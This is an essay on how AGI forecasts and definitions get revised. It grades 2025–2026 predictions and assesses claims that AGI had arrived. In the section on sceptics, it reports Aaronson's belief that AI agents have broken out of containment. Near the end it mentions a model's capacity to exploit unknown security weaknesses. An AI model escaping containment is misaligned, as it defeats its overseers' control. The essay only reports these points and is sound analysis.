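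Patel also has an explanation, which he illustrates with a dinner conversation. A biologist there said her work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that this was a textbook problem and that training a model for it would be easy. Patel thinks this reply overlooks why people are worth employing. They learn hundreds of small tasks like this at work, without anyone having to build a training programme for each laboratory's slides. If he is right, developers can't automate even one whole job by giving a model a fixed set of skills in advance.

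Revising a prediction about how AI will reach a milestone is different from revising the milestone itself. Patel's essay describes AGI as AI that could completely automate 95 per cent of knowledge-work jobs. By that definition, his prediction that three abilities would be enough was wrong, but correcting it doesn't change the milestone. If he had instead defined AGI as AI with those three abilities, AI would have met his definition. He could then adopt a stricter definition for the future, but he would have to say that AI had reached the old milestone.

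Later events have only partly supported his explanation. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) recalls that in late 2025 a series of Patel's interviews persuaded much of the industry that AI needed some major advance before it could do significant jobs, such as continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience. Within two months, programmers were handing large projects to AI agents, although Wiblin could find no progress on any of the supposed obstacles. Patel had expected AI models to start earning hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030, with significant progress on continual learning. By July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were already on track for a combined annual rate of over $200 billion by the end of the year. People can evidently misjudge which abilities a useful system needs, as well as which are enough.

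### The charge that nothing would count

Patel expects to revise his standard again, and predicts that by 2030 he will be saying that AI has made great progress but still needs "X, Y, and Z" to be AGI. A critic could reply that someone who always finds another missing requirement will never have to admit that AGI has arrived.

In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) makes a similar complaint about AI sceptics in general, calling their habit a "neverending shell game". They treat AI's latest achievement as something nobody ever doubted, forget that they doubted it themselves, and promise to reconsider after the next one. He recalls that twenty years ago, many people thought the time to panic would be when AI agents broke out of containment and AI solved major mathematical problems, even the Millennium Problems, which carry million-dollar prizes. Even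 his most sceptical colleagues would have agreed. He thinks these things have now happened, and he has changed his view accordingly.

AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium Problems, in November 2026. Eliezer Yudkowsky explains why this proof is harder to dismiss than earlier ones in a comment reproduced in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Until then, one could reasonably ask whether the famous problems AI had solved just happened to be easy for it. But the Riemann hypothesis was the problem people had most often named in advance as a warning sign, so nobody had selected it after the fact. According to Yudkowsky, forecasters still expected a proof in 2035 one week before it appeared. They already had a strong hint by then, since *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) notes that OpenAI had announced 722 manuscripts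 on important open problems six weeks before the proof.

None of this obliges a sceptic to call the system AGI. Yudkowsky himself concludes that the methods should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, and much work can't be tested that way. But the sceptics Aaronson describes had promised to take the danger seriously, and they can do so without changing their definition of AGI.

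Patel names a result that would contradict his position. If AI completely automated 95 per cent of knowledge-work jobs, he could no longer say that something was missing. This is a reasonable standard for judging whether AGI has been reached, but it would be met too late to be a useful trigger for safety measures. Patel also expects to revise again, and his forecast is consistent with that. He puts AGI a decade or two away, as he should if he already thinks continual learning will prove insufficient.

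### Rules for revising a criterion

The rules below separate a fair revision from an excuse. They apply to forecasts as well as to criteria.

1. *Say beforehand what would change your mind.* Write down what each possible result would do to your estimate, including the result you don't expect.
2. *Revise for future tests only.* If a criterion turns out to be too easy, write a harder one for the next system. The system that met the old one has still met it.
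3. *Keep the old verdict on record.* The State of AI Report publishes the grades of all 69 forecasts it made from 2018 to 2025, including 23 misses. It counts 33 as hits and 13 as partly right, so it scores 48 per cent, or 57 with half marks for the partial ones. Readers can see both figures and choose.
4. *Give a reason that predicts something new.* "The test was too easy" fits any pass. "The answers were online" predicts that scores will fall on fresh questions, and somebody can check.
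5. *Apply the same standard to results you like.* Imagine the opposite result from the same test, and ask whether you would have looked for the same flaw.

Under the second rule, a system's pass can stand even if testers discover that it had seen the answers, which seems wrong. A good criterion prevents this by excluding leaked tasks and allowing time for corrections. If a criterion does neither, the record should show that the system met it as worded and that the result is poor evidence of ability.

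In two posts, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, comes close to following all five. Before writing *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt had seen reasons to expect very fast progress that year, which might have meant a time horizon of eight hours by August. Greenblatt reported in the post that this very fast progress had not happened, and that progress had been about 50 per cent faster than the historical rate, with no very large jumps.

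The next surprise went the other way. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) almost doubles Greenblatt's probability that AI will fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2028, from around 15 per cent to a little under 30. It reports that Greenblatt had underestimated time horizons on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. The earlier estimate was that they were about four times as long as on METR's tasks, and the new one was about 20 times.

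The explanation is that an AI system can write its own tests for such work and keep correcting its mistakes until the tests pass. If that is right, the gain should be much smaller where checking is hard or progress depends on good ideas. Greenblatt's own trials fitted this prediction. On two huge software projects, AI did what looked like three to 12 months of useful work. On a difficult AI research task, it made only a few days' to slightly over a week's progress. Greenblatt also forecasts that by the end of 2026 AI will have a 50 per cent chance of completing easily checked software tasks that would take a person years. He lists evidence against his own conclusion too, such as AI's poor judgement, which is improving more slowly than its other abilities.

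### Cotra's forecasts for 2026

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra graded the predictions for 2025 that she had entered in a public survey, whose organisers decided the outcomes. She reported on Planned Obsolescence that she had overestimated nearly all the benchmark scores. She had also underestimated AI companies' revenue, expecting an annual rate of about $17 billion when the survey's figure was $30.5 billion. She suspected that the survey had started from too low a baseline, but still counted the forecast as a bad miss.

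In the same post, her median forecast for the longest 50 per cent time horizon that METR would report by the end of 2026 was 24 hours, up from just under five. She also listed five tasks that she thought AI had about an 80 per cent chance of being able to do by then, and five harder ones at about 20 per cent. If a task was too expensive to test, she would rely on friends who understood AI's abilities well.

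By early March, Claude Opus 4.6 had a measured horizon of about 12 hours, and Cotra wrote on Planned Obsolescence that her January forecast was much too low. She now guessed over 100 hours by December, if anyone could measure it. Part of her evidence was that Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 longest tasks in METR's set at least some of the time.

Cotra also revised her opinion of the test. A one-hour task is hard to divide among several people, but a month-long project usually consists of smaller pieces that a team can share. If AI agents can organise themselves like a team, a system that reliably does 80-hour tasks might manage projects of almost any length, and the time horizon would stop being a meaningful measure. She doubted that this would fully work, because people on a project benefit from understanding all of it.

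It will be hard to tell which forecast was better. According to Newsroom America, METR's November update added tasks that should take people far longer than the original ones, so newer horizons aren't strictly comparable with the 12 hours for Opus 4.6. The 12-hour figure is also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) estimates that a systematic error in the human times, as large as the differences between people, could shift a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 either way, which would put Opus 4.6 between about 5 and 28 hours. Cotra followed the rules by leaving the January number on record, so readers can compare both forecasts with the final result.

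In August she graded the ten tasks on Planned Obsolescence, with help from the AI models Fable and Sol.

| Area | Task at about 80 per cent | Status in August | Task at about 20 per cent | Status in August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play *Pokémon* or a similar game as well as a typical ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at *Slay the Spire 2*, a card game | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Far from done |
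| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film from one paragraph | Close | Make a film of over ten minutes that could pass for a festival entry | Not done, but possible by December |
| Designing games | Make a passable two-hour story game | Probably done | Make an excellent, much longer one | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad | Done | Write a paper from scratch that a top journal could publish | Ambiguous |

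The prediction about a mathematics paper is the best test of the rules. AI had settled more than a dozen open questions, but several people told Cotra that it couldn't explain the work well enough to write the paper unaided. She had been thinking mainly of the mathematics when she made the prediction, so she called it ambiguous but "beaten in spirit". That was a good way to handle it, because the wording required a paper and she could not count a clear success, but the results were still a reason to expect faster progress in mathematics.

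She graded the games a little less strictly. Fable finished a *Pokémon* game in about 50 hours, which she thought was close to a child's time. She added that the model had used much less computation than a child's brain, although the January prediction didn't mention computation. The standard for *Slay the Spire 2* also changed. In January it was a top player, but the wording she graded in August specifies one who has been playing for 50 hours. That is easier, but AI still fell well short of it.

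Cotra estimated that AI was reaching her milestones 30 to 50 per cent faster than she had predicted. This is an overall impression that the count of successes alone could not have shown. If her probabilities were right and the tasks were independent, AI would still have about a one-in-three chance of completing all five of the tasks she had rated 80 per cent likely by December.

She did not automatically raise her January estimates for more extreme events, such as a 10 per cent chance that AI research would be almost fully automated by the end of the year. One reason was that she had chosen the ten tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI. She gave this reason after seeing the results, so it could be an excuse. But if it is right, AI should lag on work that is hard to specify, and later evidence fits this. Newsroom America reports that in METR's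 November tests, models were weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding.

### How the AI 2027 team graded itself

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over coding early in 2027 and reaches superintelligence by the end of that year. Its follow-up, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), compares the scenario with what happened and adjusts the dates to match. It estimates that measurable progress was running at about 65 per cent of the predicted speed. In the scenario, AI takes over coding about 21 months after publication. At 65 per cent speed, this would take about 32 months (21 ÷ 0.65), which moves it to late 2027.

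The predictions varied considerably in accuracy. The team had predicted that the best score on a coding benchmark would rise from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the forecast. Time horizons were growing at 104 per cent of the speed in the team's model, but at only 66 per cent of the speed in its published graph, which contained an error. The team reported both figures, but 66 per cent is the fairer grade because readers had seen the graph.

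Averaging the individual predictions would have given 75 per cent instead of about 65. The AI Futures Project rejected that method because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, and it explained the choice in a footnote. It also accepted a harsh grade on how much AI speeds up AI research. In a reply to a reader, it explained that it had overestimated the speedup at the start of 2025, so real progress during the year only raised the speedup to the level it had assumed at the start. For 2026, it named in advance the measures it would watch, including time horizons, revenue and surveys of how much AI helps researchers.

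In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. Most of the reasons were new measurements, as they should be in a revision, but one was weaker. Kokotajlo had thought an Automated Coder would need to complete three-year tasks 80 per cent of the time, and he reduced this to one-year tasks because Opus 4.6 was so impressive. The model's measured time horizon had already affected the forecast, so he may have counted it twice. If horizons double every four months, cutting the requirement to a third brings the date forward by about six months, roughly a third of the whole change.

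By August, Lifland and colleagues put progress at 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's speed. They had dropped some older predictions from the calculation, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores. They disclosed this, and the earlier grades are still public, but the two totals cover different predictions, so the increase doesn't show that progress sped up. They handled their largest error better. They had expected the public to become much more concerned about AI than a survey showed, and they kept the miss in the score even though they wondered whether they had picked a poor measure. They also admitted that they might have unconsciously chosen settings for their new model that confirmed their existing views.

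The biggest surprise came in November, when METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone was speeding progress up by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of such a speedup by then at less than 4 per cent. They now think that AI able to replace the best human researchers will probably arrive in 2027. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given it an even chance of arriving before 2029.

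When a forecaster's model gives only a 4 per cent chance to something that then happens, the model itself comes into question. Suppose the team had been 80 per cent confident in its model, and thought that if the model was wrong there was a 40 per cent chance of a speedup this large. Bayes' rule would reduce its confidence in the model to

(0.8 × 0.04) ÷ (0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.4) ≈ 29 per cent.

These figures are invented, but Lifland and colleagues responded in a similar way. They looked for mistakes in the model but reached no firm conclusions. They also checked its new dates against several simpler methods, which mostly gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

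The measurement may be wrong too. METR would not have been surprised by any overall speedup between 1.3x and 3x, and at 1.3x AI's contribution would be much smaller. Newsroom America describes the METR study as heavily redacted, so outsiders can't check much of it. Less welcome evidence deserves the same attention. Later that month, Naam calculated that the original *AI 2027* scenario implied time horizons more than 110 times as long as those OpenAI and Google had measured on their own work.

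The new forecast is specific enough to be proved wrong within about a year, which counts strongly in its favour. Its one loophole is the assumption that nobody substantially and deliberately slows AI development. If 2027 ends without such a system, the team could blame a slowdown. The team could prevent this by writing down now how large a slowdown would excuse a miss.

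## Applying the steps to the 2026 claims that AGI has arrived

In February 2026, four academics argued in Nature that AGI already existed. In September, the president of OpenAI and the chief executive of Nvidia said much the same about GPT-6 Astra. The academics gave a definition and an argument, so a judge can check whether their conclusion follows. Because the executives gave neither, a judge has to supply a definition before assessing their claims.

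### The argument in Nature

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, who work in fields from philosophy to machine learning, published a comment titled *Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear*. The summary below relies on Erika Johnson's account for the University of California and the extracts in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*.

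1. A system has general intelligence if it can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do, with real competence in many fields.
2. It does not need to be perfect, to master every field or to be superhuman, since individual people aren't either. It also does not need to work like a human brain.
3. No single test settles the matter. People infer general intelligence in each other from behaviour, conversation and problem-solving, and they should treat machines the same way.
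4. The evidence comes in tiers. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation. Next come olympiad gold medals, doctoral-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The highest is revolutionary discovery, which few people achieve.
5. Leading language models have reached the first two tiers. We credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence, so we should credit the models too.

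The second step clears up a confusion, because many people who deny that AGI exists are asking for something no person could do. The problem with the last step is that we accept weak evidence about people because their abilities usually occur together, and a model's may not. The same evidence therefore supports a much narrower conclusion about a model, so holding machines to the same standard of ability as people takes more evidence.

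The philosopher Daniel Story, commenting on Daily Nous, noticed that the definition also shifts. It starts from what humans can do, but when critics object that some of those tasks need a body, Chen and colleagues call this an anthropocentric bias and point out that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not make him less intelligent. If the definition is based on human abilities, it is hard to justify excluding some of them for being human. Restricting the definition to tasks that people can do through text or at a computer would fix this, but it would make the conclusion narrower than "human-level intelligence" suggests. *Turing cycles* (2026) makes the related complaint that Chen and colleagues' comment slips from "general intelligence" to "AGI".

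Another commenter, Will Conner, raised the issue of autonomy. Chen and colleagues accept that language models don't form independent goals and typically act only when a user starts a task. They reply that intelligence doesn't require autonomy, and compare the models to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when someone asked. Conner thinks it plausible that a general intelligence must be able to form new goals in unfamiliar situations and pursue them. Testing a model won't resolve this disagreement, because it is about what "general intelligence" means.

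### Whether behaviour is enough

Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, rejects inferring intelligence from behaviour. In principle, a big enough look-up table could contain a suitable reply to every possible typed conversation, and a machine that used it would pass any typed test without being intelligent. Maudlin grants that the table might have to be larger than the visible universe, but thinks the example still shows that what we know about how a machine works should affect what we infer from its answers. Similarly, we can usually recognise fruit in a shop at a glance, but a glance isn't enough if we know that people have been making convincing fakes.

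In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to Nature, Vannacci (2026) argues that we know language models work by statistically predicting the next token, and that this explains their behaviour without assuming they understand anything. But knowing that a model learned by predicting text doesn't tell us which abilities it learned. The same reasoning would also imply that people would no longer be intelligent once neuroscientists had explained how the brain works.

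Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus offer better evidence in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They describe a study in which people and language models judged the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. The final classifications often agreed, but when evidence was thin or conflicting, people frequently withheld a firm judgement while the models tended to answer confidently. Matching answers can therefore hide a difference that matters in practice. Because this difference still showed up in behaviour when the researchers looked at the harder cases, the study is a reason to improve behavioural tests rather than abandon them.

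Some of Quattrociocchi and colleagues' other arguments have not held up. They played down AI's mathematical proofs as mostly a rapid search through existing techniques, on problems that were sometimes merely obscure, but AI has since proved the Riemann hypothesis. They also think economic definitions of AGI are a recent departure from its original meaning, but Gubrud's 1997 definition was already about replacing human intelligence in industrial and military operations.

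In Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a discussion among readers of a philosophy blog, one commenter objects that models have far more data, memory and energy than any person. The commenter likens calling them intelligent to firing a projectile from a huge cannon, comparing its path with a bird's and announcing that we have achieved flight. The objection counts against the models if intelligence means learning efficiently, but not if it means being able to do the tasks.

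### What Brockman and Huang said

At Astra's launch on 3 September, Greg Brockman told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he said the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross "most people's AGI threshold". This is a prediction about public opinion that a survey could test, but it doesn't identify anything Astra can do that its predecessor couldn't.

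Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wrote on X on 6 September that "AGI has arrived" and congratulated OpenAI. Nvidia had supplied the chips for Astra and had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). Gary Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Huang's word alone is weak evidence because he has a financial interest in the claim, though he could still be right.

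Huang had also said in March that AGI had already been achieved. He was answering the podcaster Lex Fridman, who had asked whether AI could start a technology company and grow it to a value of $1 billion, and he added that Fridman hadn't said the company must stay that valuable (Fortune, 2026). If AGI existed in March, Astra can't have brought it about in September, unless Huang had changed what he meant by AGI.

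*Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) found that neither executive had specified a definition, test or threshold. It was published on 10 September by the AGI Society, which runs a journal and a conference on the subject. The Next Web reports instead that Brockman was using OpenAI's own definition, "systems generally smarter than humans". Brockman's interview with Stratechery supports the AGI Society's finding. He said that people have their own definitions and that AGI is "almost this blurry thing". The nearest he came to a definition was a system that can learn from its user and adapt to the user's needs, but he did not say how well it must do this.

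Even OpenAI's phrase would have left much undefined. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Rebecca Johnson, an expert on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, asks which humans a system must be smarter than, at what, and with which tools. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales is confident that people could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He is probably right, but a few such failures would refute only the claim that Astra matches people at everything, and most definitions of AGI require less than that.

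### Which system is on trial

Soon after these statements, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the Millennium Problem of whether the standard equations for fluid flow always have smooth solutions. AGI Society points out that a more capable internal model produced the proof. OpenAI used Astra afterwards to put the proof into a formal language and verify it, so the solution is weaker evidence for the claims about Astra than it first appeared.

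In September, AGI Society was still waiting for outside mathematicians to examine the proof. A computer has checked it, so a judge can treat the problem as solved, but Astra gets credit only for the formalisation. The Riemann hypothesis doesn't count for Astra either, because Anthropic's Claude helped to prove it. Both proofs support the claim that AI can do mathematics at the highest level, but "AI" here covers several systems, and a single system must have all the abilities that a definition of AGI requires.

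### What Astra scored

Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score depended heavily on the harness, and ARC Prize did not call the model AGI even with the better harness. The table shows some of the many other results OpenAI published at the launch, beside the best score it listed for any Claude model.

| Test | What it covers | Astra | Best Claude model listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Very hard mathematics | 97.6% | 87.8% |
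| GPQA Diamond | Difficult science questions | 96.0% | 93.7% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operating a computer, with credit for partly finished tasks | 72.6% | 70.2% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Computer use | 59.3% | 55.5% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Work through a command line | 57.9% | 55.8% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Expert questions from many disciplines | 57.2% | 65.0% |
| Internal design tasks | Design work chosen by OpenAI | 50.0% | 35.8% |
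| AutomationBench | Workplace automation | 41.4% | 31.4% |
| Internal data science tasks | Data analysis chosen by OpenAI | 40.9% | 34.7% |

The scores fall as the tests get closer to ordinary professional work. That pattern fits the other evidence of uneven abilities, but it doesn't show that Astra is worse than people at this work, because OpenAI gave no human scores for these tests. If experienced office workers averaged 35 per cent on a test, Astra's 41.4 per cent would look impressive. The low scores are also unlikely to last, since the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, got only 18.1 per cent on AutomationBench.

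OpenAI also reports each model's best score across levels of reasoning effort. This is a reasonable way to measure what a model can do, but a customer who always uses one setting may get worse results.

### Tests that nobody ran

AGI Society compared Astra with tests for general intelligence proposed over many years. It found that none was generally accepted, and some had never been tried on Astra. The table covers several of these tests and two newer schemes.

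| Proposed test | What the system must do | Evidence about Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Turing's imitation game | Pass for a person in typed conversation | Not run on Astra, though earlier GPT models provide some evidence |
| Lovelace Test | Create something its designers can't account for from its design | Not run on Astra, though earlier GPT models provide some evidence |
| Wozniak's coffee test | Go into an unfamiliar house and make coffee | No result at launch, and it would need a robot |
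| Robot student test | Take university courses as students do and earn a degree | No result at launch |
| Nilsson's employment test | Do people's jobs acceptably | No result at launch for any whole job |
| Hendrycks and colleagues' ten domains | Match a well-educated adult in every domain | No official score |
| Burnell and colleagues' ten faculties | Take the same tasks as a sample of adults | No published profile |

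Results from earlier GPT models are reasonable evidence for simple abilities that later models are unlikely to lose, such as making small talk. Later models still need to be tested, since companies train each model differently. The imitation game would be cheap to repeat. A whole-job trial would cost far more, but we would learn more from it than from any other test in the table.

### Verdicts by definition

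The next table applies ten definitions to the original Astra and to the leading public models of November, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. "Undecidable" means that the definition leaves out something a judge needs, or that nobody has collected the evidence.

| Definition of AGI | Verdict | Deciding evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues: general competence like an individual person's | Met, if physical tasks don't count | Expert-level results in mathematics, science and language |
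| Forrester: "competent AGI", the first of four stages | Met, narrowly | Astra wrote its own tools and improved its methods within a session |
| Mollick: as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer | Undecidable | No list of tasks, and Mollick himself called Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI |
| OpenAI's charter: outperforms people at most economically valuable work | Not met | No model in Epoch AI's November trial reached the standard for an employee |
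| Hendrycks and colleagues: full marks in ten domains | Not met by Astra, no score for the November models | What Astra learns in a session does not last beyond it |
| Burnell and colleagues: above the median adult in ten faculties | Undecidable | Good tests barely exist for some of the faculties |
| Chollet: learns new skills as efficiently as people | Undecidable | Astra did so in small games, but nobody has tested a wide enough range of skills |
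| Gubrud: usable wherever industry or the military needs human intelligence | Not met | Models still need supervision for ordinary office work |
| Marcus and Brundage: eight of their ten tasks | Not met so far | Marcus knew of no successes in September, and the deadline is the end of 2027 |
| Fridman: could build a company worth $1 billion | Undecidable | The question is what AI could do, and nobody has reported a proper trial |

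The November models don't change any of the verdicts, though they are better at some things. Anthropic's launch post for Fable 5.2 reports a score of 74.2 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam with tools, well above Astra's 57.2, but none of the definitions that the models failed in September depends on answering exam questions.

Counting the verdicts would be a mistake, because the total would depend more on who chose the definitions than on the models. Huang's statement can't be marked right or wrong as it stands. The obvious standard is the charter, because OpenAI published that definition years before it built Astra, and by that standard the statement was false. Chen and colleagues make a reasonable case for what they set out to show, but their argument doesn't apply to the charter's definition.

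Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* shows how much a verdict can depend on where the bar is set. The consultancy wrote its criteria in August 2025, over a year before Astra, and kept to them, which is good practice. Its general definition describes software that acts autonomously across domains, but its first stage, "competent AGI", requires only effective work within a specific domain under close supervision. A system could reach that stage without being general or autonomous, so the name is misleading. Forrester also did the assessment itself, and found Astra just over the threshold on two of three abilities, with collaboration the weakest.

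### Choices that change the verdict

For OpenAI's charter, the answer depends on which work counts. Let *c* be the share of economically valuable work that people do at a computer, and *s* the share of that work at which a system outperforms them. A system that can only use a computer meets the "most" requirement if

*c* × *s* > 0.5.

If a judge counts only computer work, *c* is 1 and the system has to win at just over half of that work. If computer work is 60 per cent of the total, the system has to win at more than 83 per cent of the computer work. If computer work is less than half of the total, no such system can ever qualify. These shares are invented, but they show why two judges could disagree about the same trial of office work.

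The judges would also have to decide what a unit of work is. AI had already matched experts on the short, well-specified tasks in OpenAI's GDPval benchmark before Astra. If a job is a collection of such tasks, one could reasonably say that AI has met the charter's standard, or nearly met it, but not if a job also includes noticing what needs doing and being responsible for the result. The workplace trials support the stricter view, because people there rejected work that looked fine task by task.

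Memory raises a similar problem. Brockman told Stratechery that it is a detail whether a model stores memories in its own parameters or writes them on a scratchpad, and that notes have worked surprisingly well. OpenAI has since let Astra keep searchable notes during long coding sessions. Hendrycks and colleagues would treat this as disguising a missing ability, but a judge who accepts such workarounds could give Astra some credit for lasting memory.

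People also disagree about what to do when a test has no result. A judge who must answer yes or no may treat "undecidable" as "not met", reasoning that whoever makes a claim should supply the evidence. This is sensible for a public announcement or a contract, but it would be reckless for safety decisions, because an untested ability may still be dangerous.

OpenAI took precautions with Astra without needing to settle whether it was AGI. Axios reports that Astra was the first model to reach the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, because it might be able to find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI had slowed the release to add safety testing, and it gave only a small group of trusted testers access to the strongest cybersecurity abilities.
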